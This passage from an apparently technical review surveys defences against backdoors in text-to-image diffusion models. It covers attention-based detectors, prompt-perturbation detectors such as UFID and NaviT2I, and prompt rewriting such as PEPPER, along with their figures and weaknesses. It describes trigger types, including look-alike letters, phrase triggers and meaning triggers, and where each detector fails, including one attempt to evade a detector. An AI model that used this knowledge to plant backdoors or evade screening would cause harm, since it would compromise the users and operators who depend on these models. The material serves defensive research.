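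The average AUROC fell to between 64% and 68% when Wang and colleagues replaced the end marker with the start marker or with the average change over all tokens. Longer prompts made detection easier. With look-alike letters, both variants came close to 100% on prompts of more than 60 tokens, perhaps because the trigger has more words to override. DAA-S also stayed above 90% when the UNet changed, with the same backdoored text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in Realistic Vision, a heavily retrained model.

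An attacker who knows about the method could try to build a backdoor that leaves the end marker's attention undisturbed. In the one test of this kind, the AUROC of DAA-S dropped by three points, to 82.8%, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, from 80% to 56%.

The main practical gain is speed. On the same graphics card, DAA-I took 0.32 seconds per prompt and DAA-S took 0.41, compared with about 3.2 for T2IShield. DAA-I needs only the first five denoising steps and DAA-S the first six, so an operator who refuses a flagged prompt saves most of the computation needed to generate the image.

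### Checking whether nouns keep their meaning

*Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect backdoors that replace a single object. Its method, GrainPS, examines the keys and values, which the cross-attention layers compute from the text vectors, rather than the attention maps. In a clean model, "cat" and "beautiful cat" have similar projections (keys and values) because both describe a cat. But if "beautiful cat" is a trigger that makes the model draw a zebra, adding "beautiful" changes the projections a lot. Xu and colleagues call this "Semantics Misalignment". They also found it in backdoors that replace the whole picture, so one test might detect both kinds.

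GrainPS first tags each word's part of speech to find the object words, the nouns that determine the main content. It then pairs every word in the prompt with every object word. "A beautiful cat sleeping on a sofa" has seven words and two object words, "cat" and "sofa", which makes 14 pairs.

For each pair, GrainPS runs the two words together through the text encoder, and then the object word alone. It compares the projections of the two results in every cross-attention layer and averages the similarities:

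$$\text{Sim}(w,o)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\text{sim}\big(W_l\,\tau(w,o),\;W_l\,\tau(o)\big)$$

Here o is the object word, w is the other word, τ is the text encoder, and the $W_l$ are the matrices that produce the keys and values.

Some harmless words also change a noun a great deal. A motorcycle store is quite different from a store in general, so the similarity is low even without a backdoor. GrainPS corrects for this with BERT, a language model unconnected to the image model. If BERT also gives "store" and "motorcycle store" very different vectors, GrainPS treats the low similarity as normal and raises the corrected score. A trigger should stand out because it changes the noun far more in the image model than in BERT.

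A corrected score below −0.29 counts as one misalignment, or as two if the words are next to each other in the prompt. GrainPS adds up the misalignments that each word causes and compares the total with a limit of 2. One misaligned pair of non-adjacent words is therefore not enough to flag a prompt. When a prompt exceeds the limit, GrainPS identifies the word responsible without a separate search.

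Xu and colleagues obtained the threshold from clean prompts alone, by averaging the lowest 5% of the scores from 1,000 image captions. The number of captions made little difference, with a threshold of −0.291 for ten captions and −0.276 for 10,000. An operator can therefore set up GrainPS without any triggered prompts, which is a clear advantage over T2IShield's second detector. But the captions came from MS COCO and are plain descriptions of photographs. Real users type artists' names and strings of keywords, which may contain more unusual pairs and cause more false alarms.

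The test used six Stable Diffusion 1.4 models for each of four kinds of backdoor. Each model received 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts.

| What the backdoor changes | Trigger or method | Detection rate | Share of flags that were correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | look-alike letter | 94.5% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Whole picture | word | 92.0% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| One object | planted through personalisation | 86.9% | 91.0% | 88.4% |
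| One object | planted by editing weights directly | 90.6% | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Average | | 91.0% | 92.1% | 91.3% |

On the two kinds of backdoor that replace an object, T2IShield's F1 scores in the same test were 20% and 36%, so the finer analysis made a large difference. But false alarms remained a problem. Judging by the figures, GrainPS flagged about 1% of the clean prompts in the models with look-alike letters and about 17% in the models with edited weights. Those edits changed the matrices that GrainPS analyzes, which may also have shifted the scores of words that weren't triggers.

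Both refinements of the basic comparison improved detection of backdoors made by editing the model's weights. The F1 score fell by 4.2 points without the correction from BERT, and by 9.9 points when one misaligned pair was enough to flag a prompt.

GrainPS generates no picture but is still not especially fast. On their hardware, Xu and colleagues measured 11.8 seconds per prompt for GrainPS and 13.1 seconds for T2IShield. If the ratio holds elsewhere, GrainPS takes about nine tenths as long as T2IShield, while Dynamic Attention Analysis takes about a tenth as long.

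Splitting the prompt into pairs limits what GrainPS can find. It relies on one word being enough to distort the meaning of a noun when the two are paired. That covers "beautiful cat" and "mignneko", but GrainPS would probably miss a backdoor that needs a longer combination. Splitting also loses grammatical patterns and situations. "An old man feeding pigeons in a park" yields pairs such as "old man", "feeding pigeons" and "park man", none of which describes the scene. Xu and colleagues did not test structure triggers or meaning triggers.

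Chen and colleagues report that meaning triggers spread their effect over the attention maps, which weakens detectors that look for abnormal attention. So attention methods have shown some promise on only one kind of trigger without fixed words, structure triggers, and only when the backdoor replaces the whole picture.

### Who can use these detectors, and on which models

All three methods are white-box but need different access. T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis need the attention maps, which the model already produces during generation. GrainPS needs the text encoder and the key and value matrices.

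Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Sentinel* that companies usually keep their weights from outside auditors to protect trade secrets, which prevents the auditors from inspecting the cross-attention layers. They propose that the company instead hand over a log of the UNet's noise estimates, which the auditor checks for sudden jumps between steps. A company could in principle log attention maps in the same way. With 77 tokens, 16 by 16 cells and 50 steps, the log would hold just under a million numbers per prompt, slightly more than a log of the noise estimates.

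Detection from attention maps also depends on the image model's architecture. In their work on diffusion dynamics, Li and colleagues found that T2IShield's accuracy averaged about 82% on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which use a UNet with cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3.5 replaces the UNet with a transformer that processes text and image in a joint attention operation. Each image position then divides its attention among the words and all the other image positions, which changes the scale of the words' maps, so a threshold such as 2.5 no longer applies.

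GrainPS computes every layer's keys and values from the text alone, which works in a UNet because the text vectors stay the same throughout. It cannot do this with joint attention, where the text vectors change from layer to layer as they take in information from the image. Dynamic Attention Analysis relies on the end marker as a summary of the prompt. That role is less clear in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which adds a text encoder, T5, in which every token can take in information from the whole sentence.

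Li and colleagues adapted their own detector to read the joint attention weights, along with the noisy image and the noise estimates. It detected look-alike letters with 91.2% accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 98.2% on version 1.5. The attention weights alone might not have been enough, since they gave only 63.5% accuracy in a separate test with a zero-width space on version 1.5, compared with 99% for all three sources together. Li and colleagues left T2IShield out of their comparisons on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and on PixArt-α, another transformer model, so its accuracy on either remains unknown.

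## Detecting triggers by altering the prompt and comparing results

UFID changes a prompt, sends it again and compares the pictures, so it works for a customer who has no access to the model's attention maps. NaviT2I also changes the prompt, but compares activity inside the network after a single denoising step, which takes much less computing time.

### Comparing images from several versions of a prompt

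UFID rests on a causal argument. The text of a clean prompt determines the picture, so changing the text should change the picture. Guan and colleagues treat a backdoor attack as a confounder, a hidden common cause, because the attacker chose both the trigger in the prompt and the target in the picture. The trigger then leads to the target regardless of the rest of the prompt, so pictures from several versions of a triggered prompt should resemble each other more than pictures from several versions of a clean one.

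Guan and colleagues also give a proof, but it is for models that generate images from noise without a prompt. They assume that clean images vary more than triggered ones by a certain margin, then derive that a gap remains after small random changes to the noise. Tests are needed to determine whether a backdoor in a text-to-image model meets that assumption.

UFID varies a prompt by appending a random phrase, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", because a program can't add a little noise to words as it can to numbers. By default it makes four variants. Appending is a mild change in Stable Diffusion because later tokens can't affect earlier ones in its text encoder. The vectors of the original words, including any trigger, therefore don't change.

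UFID generates an image for each version, turns the images into vectors with CLIP's image encoder, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. It treats the images as points in a graph and the similarities as the strengths of the lines between them. The graph density is

$$DS=\frac{\sum_{m<n}\text{sim}(y_m,y_n)}{M(M-1)}$$

where M is the number of images and $y_m$ is the vector of the m-th image. Four images form six pairs. Suppose their similarities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.96 for a triggered prompt. They add up to 5.6, and the density is 5.6 / 12 ≈ 0.47. For a clean prompt with similarities of 0.50, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.50, it is 3.2 / 12 ≈ 0.27. UFID flags a prompt if the density exceeds a threshold.

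UFID sets its threshold using clean prompts, 20 by default. It generates an image for each, calculates every image's average similarity to the others, and uses the highest average. UFID calculates density by dividing the total pairwise similarity of M images by M(M−1), which is twice the number of pairs, so the density is half the average similarity and can't exceed 0.5. The threshold can, so anyone implementing UFID has to put the two on the same scale before comparing them.

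The threshold also comes from pictures of 20 different prompts, while the density comes from pictures of one prompt with small additions. A long, detailed request for the Eiffel Tower at night still produces the Eiffel Tower at night when "Iron Man" is added to the end. The pictures from these variants may well resemble each other more than pictures of unrelated prompts do, which would cause a false alarm. If a prompt fills all 75 available token positions, the software cuts off the added phrase, so every variant is the same prompt.

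Guan and colleagues tested UFID on captions of celebrity faces and of Pokémon characters.

| Trigger | What the backdoor changes | AUROC, faces | AUROC, Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mignneko" | whole picture, always the same cat | 96% | 94% |
| Look-alike letter | whole picture, a drawing of a bird | 90% | 91% |
| Look-alike letter | style, to black and white | 87% | 87% |
| Placeholder word for a dog | one object, to a toy cat | 82% | 81% |

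Detection is less accurate when the backdoor's target leaves more of the image to the prompt. With the toy cat as the target, UFID caught 72% of the triggered prompts with faces, and about a quarter of the prompts it flagged had no trigger. Accuracy also depends on the image encoder. When Guan and colleagues replaced CLIP's encoder with one trained to classify photographs, the AUROC for "mignneko" on the Pokémon captions dropped from 94% to 64%.

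Both sets of captions cover a much narrower range of subjects than the prompts sent to a public service. Pictures of 20 faces resemble each other far more than pictures generated from 20 random prompts, so the threshold in this test was probably stricter than it would be in general use.

### When the trigger controls only part of the picture

Like T2IShield, UFID relies on trigger dominance, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues trace to defences for classifiers. A classifier outputs a single label, so a trigger that changes the output changes all of it. But a backdoor in a text-to-image model can change one part of a picture while the prompt still determines the rest.

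Suppose a prompt describes a motorbike outside a café, and UFID appends four different phrases. If the target is a fixed portrait, every picture shows the portrait and the graph is dense. If the target is a small patch in one corner, the pictures show different street scenes, and the patch barely affects the output of an encoder that summarises the whole image. If the backdoor turns the motorbike into a bicycle, the pictures vary as much as pictures of a motorbike would. If the target is a style, the pictures are moderately similar, since scenes in the style of Rembrandt share their colours and lighting but not their content.

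Zhai and colleagues also tested the assumption by masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt and recording how the share of strongly active neurons changed, using 500 prompts for each measurement. Masking the word had almost no effect in two models whose backdoors replace the whole picture. It did change neuron activity in two others, whose backdoors change a patch or an object, so the ordinary words still affected the picture. The same study measured an AUROC of 99.9% for UFID on the trigger "mignneko" but only 42.7% on "beautiful cat", a trigger that changes one object.

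Guan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They tried a backdoor that draws a bicycle instead of a motorbike when the prompt contains a zero-width space, and the densities of clean and triggered prompts were hard to tell apart. As a remedy, they added a check of how well the picture matches the prompt:

$$\text{score}=(M-1)\,DS-\text{sim}(\text{prompt},\text{image})$$

Here CLIP measures the similarity between prompt and image, and the factor M − 1 brings the density to a comparable scale. Suppose a clean and a triggered prompt both have a density of 0.27 with four images, which contributes about 0.8 to each score. Subtracting a match of 0.30 for the clean prompt's motorbike and 0.24 for the triggered prompt's bicycle gives scores of 0.50 and 0.56, so the triggered prompt is now slightly more suspicious. With this addition, the AUROC was 94% for a backdoor that changes an object, 90%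 for a patch and 86% for a style. The test used 100 prompts of each kind, all written by ChatGPT.

Other evidence suggests that these figures are optimistic. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the match between prompt and image on its own. The match scores clearly separated clean from triggered prompts when the backdoor replaced the whole picture, but mostly overlapped when it changed only part of the picture. One wrong object has little effect on a single score for the whole image, especially if the prompt mentions many things.

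BlackMirror, the detector in that study, checks individual objects instead. It also needs nothing but prompts and images:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A second model, which can answer questions about images, lists the objects in the picture several times, and the program keeps those that appear in at least half of its lists.
2. Objects in both the prompt and the picture count as safe. An object that appears in only one of them is suspicious.
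3. The program removes randomly chosen safe objects from the prompt and generates new pictures.
4. The second model estimates how likely it is that each new picture contains the suspicious object. If an unrequested object keeps appearing, or a requested one keeps failing to appear, the program flags the prompt.

The last two steps are meant to distinguish a backdoor's target from objects that clean models add unprompted, such as a tree behind a dog. Those objects tend to disappear when the prompt changes, while a backdoor's target persists. Similar checks for patches and styles run in parallel.

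Li and colleagues assume that the safe objects have nothing to do with the trigger. That is reasonable when the trigger is a zero-width space, but not when it is a situation the prompt describes. Suppose the trigger is an old man feeding pigeons in a park, and the backdoor gives the man a red hat. The man, the pigeons and the park all appear in the picture as requested, so BlackMirror counts them as safe. If it then removes the pigeons from the prompt, the hat disappears because the trigger is gone, and BlackMirror may classify the hat as a harmless quirk of the model.

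### Masking one word at a time

NaviT2I measures how much each word affects the network's activity. It skips very common words, replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding marker, and runs the first denoising step from the same starting noise every time. Masking a trigger should change the activity more than masking an ordinary word, because it switches the backdoor off. This can work even if the backdoor changes only a patch or an object in the image.

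Zhai and colleagues justify stopping after the first step with a theorem about how much the prompt can influence the noise estimate:

$$\lVert\epsilon(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,t,c')\rVert\le O\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-1/(2\sigma_t^2)}\right)$$

The left side is the difference between the estimates for two prompts, c and c′, given the same noisy image. On the right, $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise left at that step. The theorem assumes a perfectly trained model and a finite set of possible images, each with a probability of at least α under any prompt. The exponential falls from 0.61 when $\sigma_t$ is 1 to about 0.000004 when $\sigma_t$ is 0.2, so at the lower noise level two different prompts lead to almost the same estimate.

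The theorem limits the influence of all words in late steps, but it does not show that a trigger has more influence than other words in early steps. The evidence for that comes from measurements, in which triggers stood out most during the first steps. Detection also got worse when Zhai and colleagues measured the activity later in the process. However, the best time depends on the measurement. NDDL, a detector that Li and colleagues built to follow changes from step to step, worked best in the middle of the process and worst at the start.

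To compare two runs, NaviT2I calculates the average absolute change in the outputs of each layer and adds up the layers. (In convolutional layers, which process the image grid with small sliding filters, it first averages each channel over the grid.) Let δ be this total for the original prompt c and the version $c_k$ with the k-th word masked. NaviT2I divides it by the distance between the two outputs of the text encoder T:

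$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert T(c)-T(c_k)\rVert}$$

The division is necessary because masking an important ordinary word can also change the activations a lot. Masking "pizza" in a prompt for a pizza on a table might change the activations by 6 and the text vectors by 5, which gives 1.2. Masking a trigger might change the activations by 8 but the text vectors by only 2, which gives 4. If the backdoor is in the text encoder, masking the trigger can also change the text vectors a lot, so the division could hide the trigger. Even so, NaviT2I detected both text-encoder backdoors in the main test almost perfectly.

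The score for the whole prompt compares the largest value with typical ones:

$$S=\frac{\max(V)}{\text{mean}(V')}$$

V′ contains the values below the 75th percentile of V, so the trigger itself doesn't raise the average. In the prompt "red boat on a calm lake at sunset latte", where "latte" is the trigger, the six content words might have the values V = (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0, 4.0). The 75th percentile is 1.175, which removes 1.2 and 4.0. The other four values average 1.0, so S = 4.0. Using the 50th percentile instead, or keeping all the values, changed the average AUROC by less than half a percentage point.

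NaviT2I sets its threshold at the mean score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If clean prompts have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.86, and the prompt with "latte" is well above it. The operator needs no triggered prompts to set the threshold. But if the clean scores follow a normal distribution, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed it and be falsely flagged.

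Zhai and colleagues chose 1.2 because it gave the highest accuracy in tests where half of the prompts were triggered. With 1.5, only 6.7% of clean scores would exceed the threshold if they were normally distributed, and average accuracy over the eight backdoors falls from 89.3% to 88.3%. (The preprint gives an average of 77.0% for this setting, which doesn't match its results for the individual backdoors.) On a service where triggers are rare, 1.5 looks like the better choice, although it lowers accuracy on "beautiful cat" from 71.7% to 66.8%.

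### How well NaviT2I works

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and eight backdoors, with 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts for each. The prompts were photo captions from MS COCO.

| Trigger | What the backdoor changes | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | whole picture | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| "kitty" | whole picture | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| "mignneko" | whole picture | 99.9% | 98.9% |
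| Look-alike letter | style | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| Zero-width space | a patch | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| "I like this photo." | a patch | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| "* car" | one object | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| "beautiful cat" | one object | 85.5% | 71.7% |
| Average | | 96.3% | 89.3% |

NaviT2I easily detected most of the backdoors that change only part of the picture, so Zhai and colleagues overcame the main weakness of UFID and T2IShield. Its accuracy is often much lower than its AUROC because of the threshold. For the first look-alike letter, for instance, accuracy rose to 93.5% with the multiplier of 1.5, which means many of the errors had been false alarms.

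The two weakest results both involve triggers made of several ordinary words. Masking any one word should switch off a backdoor that needs all of them. This fits "* car" well but "I like this photo." less well, since a model that has learned to respond to part of that sentence may still produce the patch when one word is missing. The reason for the low score on "beautiful cat" is less clear, but this trigger stood out less from ordinary words than "mignneko" did in the measurements of network activity.

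Longer prompts seem to make the sentence trigger easier to detect. In a second test, on captions from the photo site Flickr with about ten content words instead of six, its AUROC rose to 95.1%. The trigger makes up a smaller share of a longer prompt, which leaves more ordinary words for comparison. Zhai and colleagues also switched to Stable Diffusion 1.5 for this test, so prompt length may not be the only cause. They kept the threshold from the first test, and average accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.3%, so an operator may not need a new threshold for every kind of prompt.

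A third test used Stable Diffusion 3.5. NaviT2I can run on its transformer because the method compares activations, which every network has. NaviT2I's AUROC was still 99.9% for the look-alike letter that replaces the whole picture, but it fell from 99.8% to 82.8% for the one that changes the style. Zhai and colleagues tested only these two backdoors, both planted in a text encoder, so the result is weak evidence of how well NaviT2I detects backdoors in the transformer itself.

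UFID failed on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with AUROCs of 48.3% and 54.5%. Zhai and colleagues found that small changes in the prompt strongly affect this model's images, so even the backdoor that replaces the whole picture no longer gave consistent results. The T5 text encoder may be one reason, because an appended phrase can change the vectors of all the words before it. Li and colleagues later found that UFID's accuracy on the same model was below 50%.

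### The cost of checking a prompt

Zhai and colleagues timed the methods on one consumer graphics card, one prompt at a time. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how much longer a user with a clean prompt waits for a picture.

| Method | Denoising steps | Time per check | Added wait for a clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | about 7 | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
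| T2IShield | 50 | 7.4 seconds | almost none |
| UFID | 200 | 33.0 seconds | about 25 seconds |

NaviT2I decides fastest of the three, but T2IShield spends nearly all of its 7.4 seconds generating the picture the user asked for. T2IShield therefore uses less computing time overall on a service where almost every prompt is clean, and NaviT2I's advantage is its better detection. UFID also generates the requested picture during its check, but it has to generate the other pictures as well.

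UFID's delay depends on the hardware, because a machine with enough memory can generate all the versions at once. Guan and colleagues used a server with four data-centre GPUs and found only a slight increase in the time per image. The total computation is still about four times as large.

NaviT2I takes longer on longer prompts, since it runs one step for the original prompt and one for each content token. At the speed in the table, a Flickr caption takes about two seconds. A prompt with 75 content tokens would need 76 steps, more than generating the image takes, but prompts that long almost always include common words like "a" and "on", which don't count as content tokens.

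### When no single word stands out

NaviT2I's score depends on one word having much more effect than the others. When the trigger is a situation, the effect can spread over the whole sentence. Suppose the trigger is again the old man with his pigeons, and a user writes "an old man scatters crumbs for pigeons in a park". If each of the six content words contributes to the situation, the values might be V = (2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 2.0, 2.3). The 75th percentile is 2.175, so 2.2 and 2.3 are excluded from the average. The remaining values average 2.0, and dividing the largest value by this average gives S = 2.3 / 2.0 = 1.15.

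That is far below the 4.0 of the prompt with "latte" and below the threshold of 1.86, so NaviT2I lets the prompt through. Yet five of the six values are about twice as high as before. The score doesn't reflect this increase because it compares the words of a prompt only with one another, and doubling all the values leaves S unchanged.

An operator could also compare the average of V with its usual level for clean prompts. This might catch the example, but only if masking one word weakens the backdoor. Even without "crumbs" or "old", the prompt describes a man and pigeons in a park, so the model may still produce the target, and all six values could look normal. Masking two words at a time would change the situation more, but it requires 15 runs for six content words and 45 for ten.

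The biblical-style test by Zhai and colleagues can't settle the matter, because that backdoor barely worked.

UFID has the opposite strengths. Its variants keep the full text of the prompt, so "an old man scatters crumbs for pigeons in a park Iron Man" still describes the situation. If the target fills the picture, all the variants should produce it, and UFID could detect the trigger even if no single word stands out. But if the target is only a red hat, the pictures differ as much as those from a clean prompt, and UFID misses the trigger.

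A structure trigger is harder to preserve because the added words can disturb the grammatical pattern. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li and colleagues tested such a trigger and measured an AUROC of 54.9% for NaviT2I, close to guessing, and 13.7% for UFID. UFID's score is so far below 50% because the pictures from triggered prompts were usually less alike than those from clean ones. This could happen if only some of the appended phrases switched the backdoor off, since UFID would then be comparing the target with ordinary pictures.

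## Rewriting the prompt before generation

A deployer can also skip detection and change every prompt, in the hope that the change will disable any trigger. This requires no attention maps, extra images or threshold, and no user gets a refusal. But the great majority of the prompts it changes never contained a trigger.

### Changing words and letters

Chew and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 with software that changes the prompt before the text encoder processes it. The software first replaces look-alike letters. It can then swap words for synonyms, using a table of word vectors, or translate some of them, so that "white cat" becomes "white gato". Finally, it deletes, inserts or swaps letters at random, which might turn "beautiful car" into "beautful car".

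A plot of the text vectors suggests why such small changes can be enough. In the clean model, "beautiful car" lay close to variants such as "beautiful automobile". In the backdoored model, it lay close to the target, the chow chow (a dog breed), but the variants had not moved. Replacing the phrase with one of those variants therefore produces a car again.

The table shows the results for six string triggers. A lower FID means better image quality.

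| Trigger | Changes besides look-alike replacement | Attack success before | Attack success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oriya letter | random letters | 100% | 0% | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| Armenian o | random letters | 100% | 0% | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| "latte coffee" | random letters | 99% | 28% | 28.9 | 22.7 |
| "mignneko" | synonyms, random letters | 100% | 30% | 38.7 | 26.1 |
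| "beautiful car" | random letters | 100% | 0% | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| "[V]" | random letters | 100% | 0% | 41.9 | 31.1 |

Misspelling probably caused most of the effect on the triggers that were words and phrases. None of the six settings used translation, and the only one that used synonyms applied them to an invented word, which has none. The two triggers that partly survived belong to backdoors in the UNet, and the others to backdoors in the text encoder. If the encoder still gives a misspelled "latte coffee" much the same vectors as the correct spelling, a backdoor in the UNet can respond to them.

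Chew and colleagues chose different settings for different attacks, which a deployer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. The share of words changed matters a lot. If the software alters half of the words at random, a one-word trigger survives in about half of the prompts. A two-word trigger survives in about a quarter, because changing either word breaks it. Altering every word would break both triggers, but it would also misspell the words describing what the user wanted to see.

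FID improved in all six cases, which Chew and colleagues take as a sign that the changes do little harm. But FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. The 3,000 test prompts described celebrity faces, so a realistic face with the wrong hair colour would hardly affect the score.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, independently tested the defence, using only synonyms, on four backdoors that replace a dog with a cat. The last column is calculated from the changes they report.

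| Trigger | Attack success without defence | Attack success with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| ô | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| Zero-width space | 40.3% | 83.3% |
| "[V] dog" | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| "beautiful dog" | 61.1% | 45.0% |

Replacing words with synonyms doesn't remove special characters, so it failed on the first two triggers, as expected, but it is unclear why the zero-width space became more effective. It stopped only some of the attacks triggered by phrases. It preserved the content of clean prompts well, changing the share of requested details that appeared in the pictures by less than a quarter of a percentage point. For a fifth backdoor, triggered by "latte coffee", FID rose by 110 points, so the effect on image quality seems to depend heavily on the prompts and settings.

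*Trigger without Trace* reports that, for structure triggers, changing every word in the prompt left an attack success rate of 35% and badly damaged the pictures from clean prompts.

### Describing the same picture in distant words

Replacing the whole trigger with synonyms can fail to disable a backdoor. In one example from *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a backdoor on "beautiful cat" still produced its target, a zebra, when the prompt used "pretty neko" instead (neko is Japanese for cat). The backdoor had spread to phrases with similar vectors, so a safe replacement needed a less similar vector.

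PEPPER uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to replace words in the prompt with words that have a different meaning but describe something that looks the same in a picture. For example, "latte" might become "beige beverage". It also has the model add small, unobtrusive details that make the prompt slightly longer. The image model then receives the rewritten prompt instead of the user's. PEPPER doesn't need access to the image model's weights, so customers of an online service can use it too.

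The idea of visual substitutes comes from research on getting unsafe requests past filters. An operator who uses PEPPER should therefore also run any content filter on the original prompt, because the rewrite may omit the words the filter detects.

The added details are meant to draw attention away from the trigger. At each image position, the tokens' attention weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, the trigger gets 0.10 in a ten-token prompt and 0.04 in a 25-token prompt. However, Stable Diffusion always processes 77 tokens, filling unused places with end markers, so extra words dilute the trigger only if they receive more attention than the end markers they replace.

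Chew and colleagues tested PEPPER on Stable Diffusion with nine triggers. The short prompts were "a photo of" plus the trigger, and the long ones combined the trigger with one of 100 photo captions. The table gives the attack success rates as judged by GPT-4o.

| Location of backdoor | Trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Oriya letter | 94% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
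| Text encoder | Armenian o | 99% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Text encoder | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Text encoder | "[V]" | 100% | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| UNet | "latte coffee" | 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| UNet | "sks" | 53% | 0% | 39% | 3% |
| UNet | "[V]" | 97% | 8% | 41% | 12% |
| UNet | "beautiful cat" | 100% | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| UNet | "mb pen" | 100% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

PEPPER stopped nearly all attacks through the text encoder. The look-alike letters are easy to stop, since any rewrite in ordinary English letters removes them. The results on long prompts don't show how well PEPPER handles "beautiful cat" and "mb pen", because those backdoors hardly worked on long prompts even without PEPPER. Short prompts are a better test of these two, and "beautiful cat" still worked on them about a fifth of the time with PEPPER.

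PEPPER's clear failure is on the trigger "latte coffee". One of its rewrites replaced the phrase with "a cup of creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which still describes a latte. The backdoor seems to respond to descriptions of the drink as well as to its name.

Image quality also fell. On long prompts, FID was 27% to 42% higher with PEPPER than without a defence, and on short prompts it was up to three times as high. Chew and colleagues attribute most of the increase on short prompts to harmless differences in style, since "a photo of beautiful car" doesn't specify the lighting or setting. This is plausible, but some rewrites change more than the style. A stone tower became "a tall granite pillar", and a car became a "metallic chariot", which an image model might render as an actual chariot. GPT-4.1 also treated the meaningless trigger "sks" as the name of a rifle and wrote a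 prompt for a collection of rifles.

Three people checked 200 of the pictures for the backdoor's target and agreed with GPT-4o in 98.5% of cases. This supports the attack success rates, but it doesn't show whether the pictures still matched what the user asked for.

A smaller model, Gemma3-4b, gave similar results to GPT-4.1. An operator can run it locally, so users' prompts don't have to go to another company.

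### Combining PEPPER with a detector

PEPPER's output is an ordinary prompt, so a detector can check it before the user gets a picture. UFID is a good match because it is best at finding backdoors that replace the whole picture, such as the one on "latte coffee". Together, the two reduced attack success, as measured with GPT-4o, to 0% for all nine triggers on short prompts and to at most 3% on long ones.

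The results were less favourable with CLIP, the other automatic judge, which still found the target for 30% of the short "beautiful cat" prompts and 12% of those with the UNet trigger "[V]". These success rates also don't measure how many clean prompts UFID would refuse.

T2IShield was less helpful. With PEPPER, it left the attack on "latte coffee" at 45% on long prompts and 100% on short ones.

### When the user asked for the trigger

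*Probe before You Talk* (2025), a study of backdoors in language models, says that defences based on paraphrase assume paraphrasing removes the trigger but preserves the meaning of a normal prompt. That makes sense when the trigger is a string, but a paraphrase that preserves the prompt's meaning also preserves a trigger defined by its meaning.

Suppose a user types "a beautiful cat watches an old man feeding pigeons in a park". One model has a backdoor triggered by the phrase "beautiful cat", and another has one triggered by the situation of an old man feeding pigeons in a park. The table shows three rewrites, each further from the original than the last.

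| Rewrite | Phrase "beautiful cat" | Old man feeding pigeons | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A pretty cat looks on as a pensioner scatters crumbs for pigeons in the park" | gone | still there | almost nothing |
| "A sleek feline sits near a white-haired gentleman, who tosses bread to plump grey birds on a sunlit lawn" | gone | still there | some precision, since the birds may not be pigeons |
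| "A cat sits beside an old man reading a newspaper on a park bench" | gone | gone | the pigeons and the feeding |

The first rewrite removes the string, but "pretty cat" may still be close enough to activate the backdoor. The second, in the style of PEPPER, moves further from the phrase but still describes the same situation. Only the third removes the meaning trigger, by leaving out what the user wanted to see.

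A useful rewrite has to satisfy the user without activating the backdoor. When the trigger is a string, many rewrites can do this, because the user rarely cares about the exact words. But if the trigger responds perfectly to meaning, whatever the wording, no rewrite can help a user who wants exactly the scene that activates it, because every faithful description of that scene also activates the backdoor.

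PEPPER might avoid a real backdoor because the backdoor responds to the text encoder's vectors, and an unusual description could produce the right scene from vectors that the backdoor doesn't cover. But PEPPER looks for rewrites that are far from the original prompt in meaning and visually close to it, and CLIP's training on images tends to give such prompts similar vectors.

PEPPER can replace nearly all the important words in a prompt and still preserve the situation it describes. In one test, a caption about a man in a park taking a picture with his phone became "a gentleman in a green space capturing a photo with his handheld device", which keeps the man, the place and the action. If that scene were the trigger, the rewritten prompt would still contain it.

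All nine triggers in the PEPPER tests were strings, so the tests can't measure how often this would matter. Chen and colleagues report that their meaning trigger weakens as the described scene changes, but their main comparison covers T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I, not rewriting. PEPPER therefore appears to be untested on meaning triggers. The closest evidence is its failure on "latte coffee", where the backdoor had spread from the phrase to descriptions of the drink.

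A proper test would have to measure both attack success and faithfulness to the user's prompt, because replacing every prompt with "an empty beach" would stop almost any backdoor but make the model useless.

An operator could change one element of every scene, such as the action or the place. If the trigger needs all its elements, changing one may be enough to disable it. But if one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, 999 users would get a less faithful picture for each one protected. Changing only the prompts that a detector flags would spare most of those users, but the operator would then depend on the detector again, and current detectors have trouble with meaning triggers.

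Rewriting can also create a trigger by accident. A language model that adds harmless details to "an old man in a park" might well add pigeons and a bag of breadcrumbs, which would activate a backdoor if that combination were its trigger. This should be rare for any particular trigger, but the risk is a reason to keep the additions few and generic.

### Rewriting defences from 2026

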